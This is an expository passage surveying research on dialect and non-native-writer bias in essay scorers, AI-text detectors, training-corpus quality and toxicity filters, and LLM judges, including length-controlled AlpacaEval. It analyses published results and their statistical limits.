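A more basic problem is that about two thirds of the learner essays came from ELLIPSE, a collection written only by English learners and scored for proficiency, while all the native speakers' essays came from another collection, ASAP 2.0. Fan and Yun put both sets of scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and treated equal scores as equal quality. If the two sets of scores measure different things, many of the essays matched by score differ in quality. The model may also have learned differences between the collections, not just between the writers. Repeating the test with only the learners and native speakers in ASAP 2.0 would avoid both problems.

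### When language is part of the test

Whether any of these methods is a correction depends on what the test is meant to measure, which psychometricians call the construct. A science question is meant to measure knowledge of science, so grammar should affect the score only if it makes the answer unclear. Ignoring grammar would be wrong when scoring an English test, which is meant to measure English.

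Many essay tests measure both argument and language. Suppose a rubric gives up to 10 points for each. Two students each earn 8 for argument, but one earns 8 for language and the other 5, so their correct totals are 16 and 13. A method that closed this gap would give the weaker writer 3 points that the rubric doesn't allow. Kwako and Ormerod point out more generally that whether a group difference is relevant to what the test is meant to measure affects which methods of reducing bias are viable.

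Comparing students with equal human scores partly avoids this error. If raters deducted points for grammar because the rubric required it, a fair scorer should deduct them too, and the comparison allows for that. In Fan and Yun's study, the learner essays whose scores their method corrected had 4.2 grammar errors per 100 words, twice the native average. They also had longer sentences and more subordinate clauses than other learners' essays. Human raters had given these essays higher scores than the baseline model did, so raising the model's scores brought them closer to the raters' scores.

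The comparison can't show whether the raters applied the rubric properly. Feser and Tschisgale note that science teachers also tend to underrate the understanding of students who write poorly, so sending doubtful answers to a teacher may reproduce the bias. They suggest a model that finds poorly written answers and sends them to a teacher with a reminder to judge the physics separately from the writing, but they haven't tested whether the reminder works.

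Even in science, the boundary between language skill and subject knowledge isn't always clear. A student who writes "there is no air so the sound can't travel" may understand as much as one who writes "sound needs a medium". But if the course was meant to teach the word "medium", knowing it is part of the construct. The language scale in the German study included how well students' vocabulary suited the subject, so it may have partly measured their knowledge of physics. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that BRIDGE may not suit tests in which expression is part of the construct.

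A test of English as a foreign language should score learners of equal proficiency with equal accuracy, whatever their first language. Removing the difference between learners and native speakers would defeat the test's purpose. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) examines whether a language model meets this standard, using 1,100 essays from each of 11 first-language groups in the TOEFL, an English test that many universities require. It compares the model's accuracy between the groups and checks whether any differences persist across levels of proficiency.

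### Making dialect by rule

A developer can use grammatical rules to rewrite scored answers in a dialect, instead of asking a language model to imitate its speakers. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool with 189 such rules covering 50 English dialects. They are drawn from an atlas in which linguists recorded how common each grammatical feature is in each dialect.

The tool analyses the grammar of a sentence and then changes the constructions its rules cover. One rule for Singapore English turns "The boy was scolded by the teacher" into "The boy give the teacher scold". The rule moves the person who acts in front of the main verb, puts that verb in its base form and inserts "give". The tool always applies features that are obligatory in a dialect. It applies moderately common features 60% of the time and rare ones 30% of the time.

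The rules are meant to preserve meaning, so a science answer could keep its score after being rewritten in AAE. A developer could make AAE versions of the top answers and train on both. Unlike with GPT-4o's rewrites, anyone can see exactly which features the tool added. The tool isn't a direct substitute for BRIDGE, though, because learners' phrasing varies with their first language and their progress in English and doesn't follow the rules of a settled dialect.

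Ziems and colleagues tested the idea on question answering rather than grading. They trained RoBERTa on questions that the tool had put into dialect and measured F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. Switching from mainstream to AAE training raised F1 on rule-generated AAE from 76.6 to 81.1, while F1 on mainstream English fell from 81.8 to 81.6. Training on a mixture of features from all the dialects gave 80.0 on AAE and 80.6 on mainstream English. A developer who wants one model for many dialects may therefore have to accept a small loss on mainstream English.

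The gains were smaller on text that speakers had checked. For Indian English, training on rule-generated text raised F1 by 4.2 points on rule-generated questions but by 2.8 points on questions that speakers had corrected. The corrected questions started as the tool's output, so they don't show how well the training would work on text that speakers wrote freely.

### How faithful is rule-made dialect?

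When native speakers checked individual rules, 74 of the 92 with enough examples to assess were accurate more than 95% of the time. Accuracy was lower for whole questions, with 82.7% transformed correctly for Chicano English and 66.1% for Indian English. Ziems and colleagues attribute the lower figure for Indian English to its larger number of changes. If each change is right 95% of the time and a sentence has eight, the whole sentence is right about 66% of the time.

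The checks also covered dialects unevenly. Of the 72 speakers, 29 spoke Chicano English, 11 spoke Indian English and only one spoke urban African American English. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) recommends purpose-built tools such as Multi-VALUE for audits but warns that it isn't perfect. *EnDive* (2025) found that the share of texts Multi-VALUE could translate successfully varied between datasets and dialects, and used GPT-4o instead, with three example translations per dialect.

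A text can be grammatically correct without being typical of real speakers. The rules don't cover vocabulary, and they come mostly from interviews, so the spelling may differ from what people write. Ziems and colleagues say their tool may use some features more often than speakers do. A text can therefore overuse the features linguists have documented and lack all the others.

Applying the rules more often doesn't solve this. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026) tested a similar rule-based pipeline and found that its output stayed less dialectal than real text even when the pipeline applied every rule it could, because the list of features was too short. Increasing the synthetic training examples from 8,600 to 26,600 made a model much better at identifying a text's region, but changed its comprehension by no more than the normal variation between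 runs. A grader trained this way could get better at recognising a dialect without getting better at marking answers written in it.

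## Retraining AI-text detectors that flag non-native writers

Early AI-text detectors often flagged English learners' own writing as machine-written because they penalised text for being too predictable. Most other dialect and style bias has nearly the opposite cause, since toxicity and quality filters tend to penalise text that differs from mainstream English.

### Perplexity and vocabulary

A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it. Perplexity summarises how well the model predicted a whole text of N words:

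perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(word i | earlier words))

If every word in a ten-word sentence has a probability of 1/5, the perplexity is 5. Replacing one of them with a rarer word that has a probability of 1/100 raises it to about 6.7. Chatbots mostly choose likely words, so many early detectors took low perplexity as a sign of machine writing. But learners with a small vocabulary also rely on common words. (Their grammatical mistakes have the opposite effect, because a language model doesn't expect them.)

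In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 essays by US eighth-graders. The detectors were GPTZero, ZeroGPT, Originality.AI, Sapling, Crossplag, and tools from Quill.org and OpenAI. They then had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays and simplify that of the American ones. The table gives the average share of essays that the detectors flagged as AI-written.

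| Essays | As written | After ChatGPT changed the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| TOEFL | 61.22% | 11.77% (enriched) |
| US eighth grade | 5.19% | 56.65% (simplified) |

Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

The samples were small, but a gap of 56 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance. If a single detector flagged 61% of 91 essays, the sampling error would be about 10 points either way. The more serious limitations are that the groups differed in age, topic and task as well as language, and that learners who post on one Chinese site may not resemble learners elsewhere.

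The lower rate after enriching the vocabulary supports the explanation based on word choice, but enrichment isn't a usable fix. ChatGPT had edited those essays, so the detectors were also missing AI-edited text. A similar request for "literary language" cut the highest detection rate for 31 wholly machine-written admission essays from 100% to 13%. Liang and colleagues note that learners might, paradoxically, need AI to avoid being falsely accused of using it.

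### Training on the people to be judged

Jiang, a research scientist at the testing organisation ETS, and colleagues tried a more direct fix in 2024. They collected 20,000 essays on 50 writing tasks, half written by people taking the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools, and half by ChatGPT. They trained detectors on perplexity and on linguistic features from e-rater, ETS's automated essay scorer. On essays held back from training, the best detector was nearly 100% accurate and showed no evidence of bias against non-native speakers.

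If a detector is 99.5% accurate, its false positive rates can't differ much between groups that each wrote a large share of the human essays. Suppose it makes 100 mistakes on 20,000 essays, of which humans wrote 10,000 and non-native speakers wrote 5,000 of those. Even if every mistake were a false accusation against a non-native speaker, their false positive rate would be 2%.

The detector still used perplexity, so the fix can't have come from dropping it. What probably matters is which human writers a detector learns to compare AI text with. The evidence that a text is AI-written depends on

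p(text | AI) / p(text | human writer)

Suppose 90% of AI essays have low perplexity, compared with 5% of native speakers' essays and 45% of learners' essays. Low perplexity is then 18 times as common in AI essays as in native speakers' essays, but only twice as common as in learners' essays. If all the human-written essays in a detector's training data come from native speakers, the detector will treat low perplexity as strong evidence of AI writing, even in a learner's essay. If the training data includes learners' essays, the detector has to rely more on other features.

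Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, notes that a plain perplexity score omits the denominator of this ratio. Newer methods such as Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT partly restore it by comparing a text's predictability with a baseline. In his tests, plain perplexity scored a formal human text as more machine-like than an informal one 67.5% of the time. Binoculars did so 45.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

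The ETS result covers one exam and one chatbot, and ETS was testing its own detectors. *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (2024) cautions that accuracy depends on context and on the comparison texts, and calls for tests with newer language models.

### Open detectors and English learners

Far larger tests than the 2023 test have found a smaller and less consistent penalty. In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) ran 16 publicly available detectors on 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, including 10,664 by English learners. Twelve of the 16 rated learners' essays as more machine-like on average. In four of them, learner status had a statistically significant effect and accounted for at least 5% of what their statistical model explained.

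Two of those four were worse than chance at recognising AI text in this setting, so nobody should use them on such essays anyway. Better detectors generally showed less bias. The best, Desklib, had an AUC of 0.994 and almost no gap between learners and other students.

The study may understate the penalty for learners because its statistical model held perplexity constant. If a detector flags learners because their writing has low perplexity, the estimated effect of being a learner leaves out that part of the penalty. The simple differences in average scores, which include it, were close to zero for several detectors but reached 0.14 for Ghostbuster and 0.18 for one version of DeTeCtive.

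Seven detectors flagged non-white learners significantly more often than other students, while only one flagged white learners significantly more often. Stowe and colleagues interpret this as a sign that race and learner status interact. Sample size could also explain the difference, because the study had 9,443 essays by non-white learners and 1,221 by white learners, so a gap of the same size was much less likely to reach significance for the white group.

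In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 open detectors on documents that non-native speakers had sent to Wordvice, an editing company where one of the researchers works. On 104,752 documents from 2018 to 2022, few of which ChatGPT could have written, false positive rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100.0% for a score based on how highly a language model ranks each word.

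These extremes partly reflect the choice of cut-off. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used 0.5 as the cut-off for all of them. A detector that gives all texts a score between 0.6 and 0.9 would flag every one, even if it scored every AI text higher than every human text. The study included no AI-written documents, so the 0.0% for Binoculars could also mean that it flags almost nothing at that cut-off. The study also included no native speakers, so it can't show whether the detectors treat native or non-native writers worse.

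### When the bias moves to other writers

Smirnov found that learners were no longer the writers most often wrongly flagged. He trained detectors on answers to general questions and then tested them on other kinds of writing. At the default cut-off, one detector flagged 70% of formal essays by native-speaking students and 33.5% of professional journalism. With cut-offs that caught 90% of familiar AI text, the detectors wrongly flagged almost none of the learners' exam essays.

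His explanation is that training mostly strengthens the underlying language model's existing ability to recognize typical text. Modern AI text is highly typical, and so is polished human prose. When he made AI text less typical by having the generator choose less likely words, 86 of 100 samples that a detector had caught passed as human.

This helps explain why the independent tests disagree. Liang and colleagues compared learners with eighth-graders, whose own mistakes may have kept them from being flagged, while Smirnov compared them with skilled native writers. The detectors and cut-offs also differed. *Who Writes What* (2025) adds that learners vary, since a beginner's errors could mislead a detector, while an advanced learner's polished text can resemble a chatbot's.

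Smirnov's results also show that a fixed false positive rate gives little protection to people outside the group used to set it. A cut-off with a false positive rate of 1% still flagged 40% of the formal essays. Recalibrating on those essays cut false positives on them from 68% to 42%, but strong training of this kind could raise the rate for another group to as much as 80%. The only fix he found was to train on labelled human writing from the affected group. This agrees with the ETS result, but it requires collecting new data for every population on which a detector will be used.

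He also claims that none of 56 existing detectors is both fair to formal writers and able to catch unfamiliar language models. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. He excluded 20 detectors that did badly on both measures, which makes the trade-off among the others look stronger. One detector, Fakespot, scored 0.995 for catching unfamiliar models and missed his fairness threshold of 0.5 by less than 0.005.

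### Commercial detectors

Vendors report very low error rates. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives Pangram's false positive rate on academic essays as 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, and cites 0.51% from its competitor Turnitin. An overall rate of 0.51% would be 5.1% for learners if they wrote 10% of the essays and received all of the false flags. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin compared learners with native writers after the 2023 study and reported a significant gap only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum.

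Independent tests confirm that some commercial detectors rarely flag human writing as AI-generated, but the tests don't measure learners and native speakers separately. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés. They also tested an open RoBERTa detector, which wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text, according to BFI's research brief of the same title (2025). When they capped the false positive rate at 0.5%, only Pangram met the cap without losing accuracy. However, they chose the cut-offs and measured performance on the same passages, so the false positive rate could be higher on new text.

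Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the versions available in June 2026 at their default settings. It used 495 human passages by 99 established authors and AI text from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the AI text came from a short prompt, and some imitated one of the authors after the model was given five samples.

| Detector | Human text flagged | AI text missed, short prompt | AI text missed, imitation | AI text missed, imitation of scientific writing |
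|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 29% |

These results show that detectors don't have to flag polished human prose. Pangram attributes its low false-positive rate to repeated hard-negative mining, or finding human texts that a detector is likely to flag and training on them. This is close to the remedy Smirnov recommends, but the independent tests can't show whether it caused the low rate or whether Pangram's examples include enough writing by learners. Even for established authors, zero errors in 495 passages is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%.

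### Short texts and other dialects

Short texts are a particular risk for learners, who may write less in the same time. Stowe and colleagues cite an earlier test in which researchers couldn't tell whether the language or the length of learners' essays had caused the errors. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Jabarian and Imas did their study, all three commercial tools lost accuracy on passages under 50 words. Pangram's error rates stayed low even on these passages, but Jabarian and Imas judged GPTZero and Originality.ai unsuitable for them.

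Detectors that penalise predictable text should flag dialect writing less often, because its spelling and grammar are harder to predict. Smirnov found almost no false positives on interviews with AAE speakers or on text that mixes Hindi and English. In the student essays, detectors also tended to flag Black students less often than others. Neither result establishes how detectors treat written AAE, because the interviews record speech and the essay results compare students by race rather than dialect.

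*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four open detectors on AAE and Singapore English, but the results are hard to interpret. Desklib's recall was 0.20 for AAE and 0.35 for mainstream American English, and the paper's descriptions of recall support two readings. It could be the share of human texts that the detector recognised as human, which would mean Desklib wrongly flagged 80% of the human-written AAE texts. It could also be the share of AI texts caught, which would not measure false accusations. The AAE texts were also tweets, which are much shorter than the essays schools check.

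### Edited text

An essay written by a learner and corrected by software is human text with some machine influence. Smirnov found that light grammar correction raised the AI score of non-native writers' essays by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the effect on fluent native writing. Liang and colleagues' vocabulary changes had the opposite effect. Correcting mistakes makes text more predictable, while adding rarer words makes it less predictable. An honest learner could therefore get into trouble for using a grammar checker, while one who let a chatbot rewrite the essay in fancier language might pass.

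Human editing can also change a detector's result. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Park and colleagues, 2026) compares results before and after editing by Wordvice, which allowed its editors to use AI grammar checkers for mechanical errors but not for rewriting. On the documents from before ChatGPT, editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% but lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 16.7% to 7.6%, though the paper gives somewhat different changes elsewhere. It criticises fairness tests for considering only who wrote a text, when how it was produced can also affect the result.

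Retraining doesn't settle how much editing should count as AI writing. Jabarian and Imas suggest a strict limit on false positives in schools, partly so that permitted grammar correction is unlikely to trigger a flag, and accept that more AI text may get through. Such a limit can let through a lot of AI text when that text is unfamiliar. When set to catch 90% of the text from language models it hadn't trained on, one of Smirnov's detectors flagged 69% of formal human essays from a new source, compared with 13% of those from a familiar source.

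## Changing the quality and toxicity filters of training corpora

A training corpus is the collection of text from which a language model learns. Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which developers usually filter for language, quality and toxicity before training. Someone whose page is removed will probably never know and so, unlike a student flagged by an AI-text detector, has little chance to dispute the decision.

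### How a quality filter scores a page

A typical quality filter scores each page by how much more it resembles a reference set, such as Wikipedia, books or news, than ordinary web pages. The developer drops the pages with low scores. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, give the score that an ideal classifier would assign after training on equal amounts of both:

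score = p(page | reference set) / [p(page | reference set) + p(page | web)]

If a dialect appears on 1 in 1,000 web pages but only 1 in 50,000 reference pages, a classifier that scores pages by dialect alone gives pages in that dialect a score of 0.02, however good they are.

FineWeb-Edu filters pages with a small classifier trained to imitate a large language model, which rated a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value.

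In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3 and ran it on 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers. Schools in urban, wealthier and better-educated areas got higher scores. Other factors being equal, schools in a wholly urban county scored about 7 points higher on a 100-point scale than those in a wholly rural one, and each doubling of local home values added 1 point. These effects are modest, and all the school and area characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

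The scores had little relation to other measures of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets scored about the same, and the scores' correlation with human marks on TOEFL essays was only 0.12. Form and topic mattered more. Among student opinion pieces, using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, while doubling the length raised it by 9.

### Sixteen filters tested on AAE

To test filters on African American English (AAE), Deas and colleagues used RedPajama-v2, a large and lightly filtered web collection. They took texts that the dialect model of Blodgett and colleagues rated at least 80% likely to be AAE, and an equal number that it rated at least 80% likely to be white-aligned. They then ran 16 filters on both sets, including a language identifier, a toxicity classifier, classifiers with various reference sets, and filters that use large language models as raters.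 Because the filters score on different scales, the researchers converted each score to the number of standard deviations from that filter's average.

Thirteen of the 16 filters, including the language and toxicity filters, favoured the mainstream texts. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as reference text, which is surprising if filters disfavour AAE because it differs from encyclopedic writing.

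Errors in the dialect labels may explain this, since the dialect model often mislabels lists of search terms and rappers' names as AAE. A good filter should drop a list of search terms, and a filter built on Wikipedia might score a page full of musicians highly. The AAE texts were also about a third shorter on average, which could lower their scores. The count of 13 out of 16 is therefore weaker evidence of a dialect penalty than it seems.

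In a second test, the researchers compared three kinds of AAE. Most filters ranked interview transcripts above tweets and song lyrics, and 12 of the 16 ranked tweets above lyrics. The test included no mainstream text of the same kinds for comparison, so it shows the effect of genre more than that of dialect.

C4, another web corpus, allows a more direct comparison because it exists both with and without its block list, which excludes any page containing a listed word.

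| | Without the block list | With the block list | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 395 million | 365 million | 8% |
| Documents labelled AAE | 447,032 | 280,604 | 37% |

The block list also changed which features of AAE remained. The missing copula ("he running") was the most common feature before filtering but was much less prominent afterwards.

### Changing the reference text

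A developer who dislikes what a filter removes can change the reference text that defines good quality for that filter. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested how much difference this makes. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and extracted the owner's interests, occupation and location from that page. They then ran ten filters on another page from each site. Four of the filters were classifiers that differed only in their reference text.

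The researchers looked at which pages would remain if a developer kept only the top 10%, and which would be removed if the developer dropped only the bottom 10%. If a filter scored all groups alike, it would keep 10% of each group in the first case and drop 10% of each group in the second.

| Reference text | Topic most often kept | Occupation or role most often kept | Occupation or role most often dropped |
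|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | News and media, 27% | Correspondent, 38% | Home inspector, 33% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | News and media, 32% | Game developer, 43% | Home inspector, 31% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News and media, 28% | Correspondent, 32% | Quilter, 25% |
| Wikipedia | Research and universities, 26% | Laureate, 35% | Wedding planner, 21% |

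The choice of reference text clearly affects whose pages are kept, but pages from some roles are often dropped with all four texts. Home inspectors, for example, were always among the five roles dropped most often. The type of filter also matters. A filter that measured how predictable a page was to a model trained on Wikipedia ranked topics quite differently from the Wikipedia classifier (correlation 0.38) and much more like a language identifier (0.86).

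Nearly all the filters that Lucy and colleagues studied favoured pages by individuals over pages by organisations, even on the same topic, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors. So filters don't simply penalise all informal writing. But the researchers did not measure race or dialect, or train language models on the filtered pages.

Style can also change a filter's score when the information stays roughly the same. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's filter rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the scores from two Nvidia filters rose by about 0.4. At a cut-off of 3, FineWeb-Edu's filter accepted 6% or 7% (the paper gives both figures) of the pages only after the rewrite.

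Part of the problem is the ratings that such filters learn from. Students scored 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower than the language model did using the same criteria. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the difference may be smaller on typical pages. Rewriting rejected pages so that they pass, which their result also suggests, would be a poor fix for dialect because it would keep the information but remove the dialect.

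### Softer cuts, mixed references and no filter

Another option is to sample pages according to their scores, so that low-scoring pages are unlikely to be included but still can be. OpenAI did this for GPT-3. *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023) describes a similar method that included some low-scoring pages to avoid the classifier's biases.

How much this helps depends on the sampling rule. One possible rule keeps a page with probability

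(2 − score)^−α

where a larger α makes the rule stricter. With α = 9, a page with a score of 0.9 has a 42% chance of getting in, and the dialect page with a score of 0.02 has a 0.2% chance. The dialect is no longer absent, but it is still about 200 times less likely to get in than the high-scoring page.

Mixing reference sets is already common. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on a family of small language models, describes a classifier whose examples of good text include textbook-style writing by language models, real educational materials, selected web pages and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. This mix is broader than Wikipedia, but most of it is still explanatory prose. A mixed reference set will raise the scores of African American English (AAE) only if it includes text in AAE.

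Dropping the quality filter can measurably lower a model's performance. Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on different amounts of a web corpus, from all of it to a small, high-scoring part. With most reference sets, stricter filtering raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions. Such gains are the main argument for quality filters, and the survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) reports that these filters usually improve performance. It also cites work in which aggressive filtering made models worse at a wide range of tasks.

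The filter improved benchmark results because it favours only part of the reference set, and that part happens to resemble the benchmarks. It does this because it gives higher scores to pages that are both like the reference set and unlike the rest of the web. This also explains why very strict filtering often made a model worse at predicting the reference text itself. Nait Saada and colleagues also discuss importance sampling, which selects pages so that the corpus as a whole resembles the reference set. Models trained on pages selected this way were better at predicting the reference text but lacked the same advantage on benchmarks.

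These gains are real, but they don't show that the rejected pages were bad. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the scores reflect similarity in style or topic more than general quality. Deas and colleagues add that the usual benchmarks are unlikely to contain AAE, so a filter could remove all of it without lowering a model's results on them.

The benchmark argument is also a poor reason to exclude AAE in particular, because there is so little of it. Restoring the 166,428 AAE documents that the block list removed would enlarge C4 by less than 0.05%. Of the quality-filter studies described here, only the one by Nait Saada and colleagues trained models on differently filtered data, and it did not test those models on dialect. It is therefore unclear how much a softer cut or a different reference set would improve a model's handling of AAE.

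### Removing toxic text from the corpus

The effect on dialect is clearer for toxicity filters, because Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, did train models on the filtered text. They scored C4 with Perspective, made three filtered versions by removing documents above different cut-offs, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each. To measure toxicity, they had each model continue each prompt 25 times and counted the prompts for which Perspective rated at least one continuation as toxic.

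They also measured loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. Lower loss means better prediction.

| Highest toxicity score allowed | Documents kept | Harmless prompts with a toxic continuation | Loss on the least toxic web text | Loss on the most toxic web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra filter | 100% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
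| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The filter worked as intended, but with the strictest cut-off, the model's overall loss was about as high as that of an unfiltered model less than a third of its size.

Welbl and colleagues then tested the models on tweets that Blodgett and colleagues had collected. The arrows show the change from no extra filter to the strictest one.

| | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
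|---|---|---|
| Loss with no extra filter | 5.53 | 4.77 |
| Effect of filtering on loss | Larger increase | Smaller increase |
| Prompts with a toxic continuation, according to Perspective | 72% → 22% | 59% → 14% |
| Average toxicity according to human raters (0 to 1) | 0.11 → 0.02 | 0.10 → 0.04 |

Before filtering, the model was already much worse at predicting AAE tweets than white-aligned tweets, with a perplexity of about 250 compared with 118, and the filter widened the gap. After filtering, Perspective still scored the continuations of AAE tweets as more toxic. Human raters found no clear difference in toxicity between the dialects, so someone who relied on Perspective might have made the filter even stricter unnecessarily.

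Some of the extra loss on AAE may come from swearing rather than dialect. Filtering made all toxic text much harder to predict, so loss on the AAE tweets would rise more if they contained more swearing.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, largely avoided this problem by using harmless AAE tweets and mainstream versions of the same tweets. They changed the finished GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, instead of its original training corpus. One method trained the model further on harmless comments, and others steered or filtered its output.

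Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on mainstream English. With one of the steering methods at an extreme strength, it was almost 400 times as high. The gap grew with the strength of detoxification for every method for which the researchers measured perplexity. Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations of 50 AAE and 50 mainstream prompts with the original GPT-2's. Detoxification reduced quality more for the AAE prompts, and the models were especially likely to change the subject.

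Both studies trace the harm to toxicity classifiers that have learned annotators' misreadings of AAE. When such a classifier filters a corpus, it removes harmless AAE, and the language model has less of it to learn from. Welbl and colleagues think that less biased classifiers might avoid the trade-off. Neither study tested this, but a developer could do so by filtering a corpus with a corrected classifier, such as the one Zhou and colleagues trained on relabelled tweets, and training a language model on the result.

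Filtering a model's output instead of its corpus looks better by these measures. Welbl and colleagues had the unfiltered model generate up to four continuations and stop at the first that a separate classifier considered harmless. This cut the share of harmless prompts with a toxic continuation from 44% to 5%, with little effect on loss. But loss is a poor test of such a filter. If the filter accepts at least a share ε of the model's texts, it can raise the loss on a text of n tokens by no more than

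−ln(ε) / n

If ε is 0.01 and the text has 100 tokens, the limit is 0.046. A filter could therefore reject almost every text in AAE and barely change the loss, even though users would almost never see AAE in the output.

### Newer toxicity filters

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) identifies eight harm-filtering strategies in 55 technical papers on language models and their data, and results for Perspective don't necessarily apply to all of them. But the toxicity filter that Deas and colleagues tested, from the open training corpus Dolma, also favoured mainstream English.

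*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) shows that how often sentences with identity words are flagged can depend heavily on the filter. It compares four filters: C4's block list, a separate list of slurs, Dolma's classifier, and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. Of the sentences mentioning Central Americans that at least one filter flagged, C4's block list flagged 99.3%, Dolma's classifier 8.1% and HateBERT 0.4%. Two linguistics students would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they checked, but their sample deliberately included many cases on which the automated systems disagreed, so that figure may not hold for flagged text in general.

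It is less clear whether current models still show the damage. In an example from *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, five of six open models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room" as the continuation of "But I ain't doing no dishes". That is only one tweet, and AAE is so rare online that a model could acquire this preference without any toxicity filter. To find out how much a current filter contributes, someone would have to train the same model with and without it, as Welbl and colleagues did.

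### AAE and imitations of it

Letting more AAE through a filter could also let in more bad imitations. Deas and colleagues found C4 texts with AAE features and asked native AAE speakers to judge them. The judges thought 51% of the texts that had passed the block list probably weren't written by native speakers. Most of those texts looked machine-made, and others came from companies trying to sound fashionable, as in "Ball out by clicking the link below."

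The annotators also judged that 24.5% of the texts reinforced stereotypes and that 28.9% would be inappropriate for a language model to write. Both rates were higher without the block list, so the list did remove some of what it was meant to. The figure for stereotypes is very uncertain, however, because the annotators agreed no more often than expected by chance.

A separate, lower cut-off for AAE would not solve this, because the developer would need a dialect detector to apply it, and the usual one is unreliable on web pages. Deas and colleagues instead recommend working with AAE speakers to choose sources more carefully. Interview transcripts are a good source of natural AAE, but few are online. Collecting more private conversations would create privacy risks, especially without the speakers' consent.

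Adding AAE to the corpus need not make a chatbot write more of it. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. Those users need a model that understands them when they write in AAE, so a test of a new corpus should measure comprehension and not count writing more AAE as a success in itself.

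## Correcting reward models and language-model judges

Developers use reward models to train chatbots and language-model judges to compare them, so a bias in either can change how chatbots write. If a judge favours long answers, for example, a developer can raise a chatbot's score just by making it wordier. Most corrections researchers have tested on these graders deal with style, not dialect.

### Setting the length difference to zero

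AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, uses GPT-4 Turbo as a judge to compare a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The judge gives the probability that each of the chatbot's answers is better, and the average of these probabilities is the chatbot's win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, found this win rate easy to manipulate. The baseline model, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo, has a win rate of 50% against itself. Telling it to be concise lowered its win rate to 22.9%, and asking it for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

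Their correction starts with a regression that predicts the judge's verdict:

P(chatbot wins) = σ[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x]

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability. The θ terms represent the general quality of the chatbot m and the baseline b. ΔL is the length of the chatbot's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ_m is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less. The last term accounts for how hard each instruction is for the baseline. After fitting the regression, the researchers set ΔL to zero for every instruction and average the new probabilities. This average estimates the win rate if both models wrote answers of equal length.

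Suppose θ_m − θ_b is −0.5, φ_m is 1, and the chatbot's answer is one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's. The length term is then tanh(−1), or −0.76, and without the instruction term, the predicted chance of winning is σ(−1.26), or 22%. Setting the length difference to zero raises it to σ(−0.5), or 38%. The actual correction for GPT-4, whose answers were a third shorter than the baseline's, was about as large, raising its win rate from 23.6% to 38.1%.

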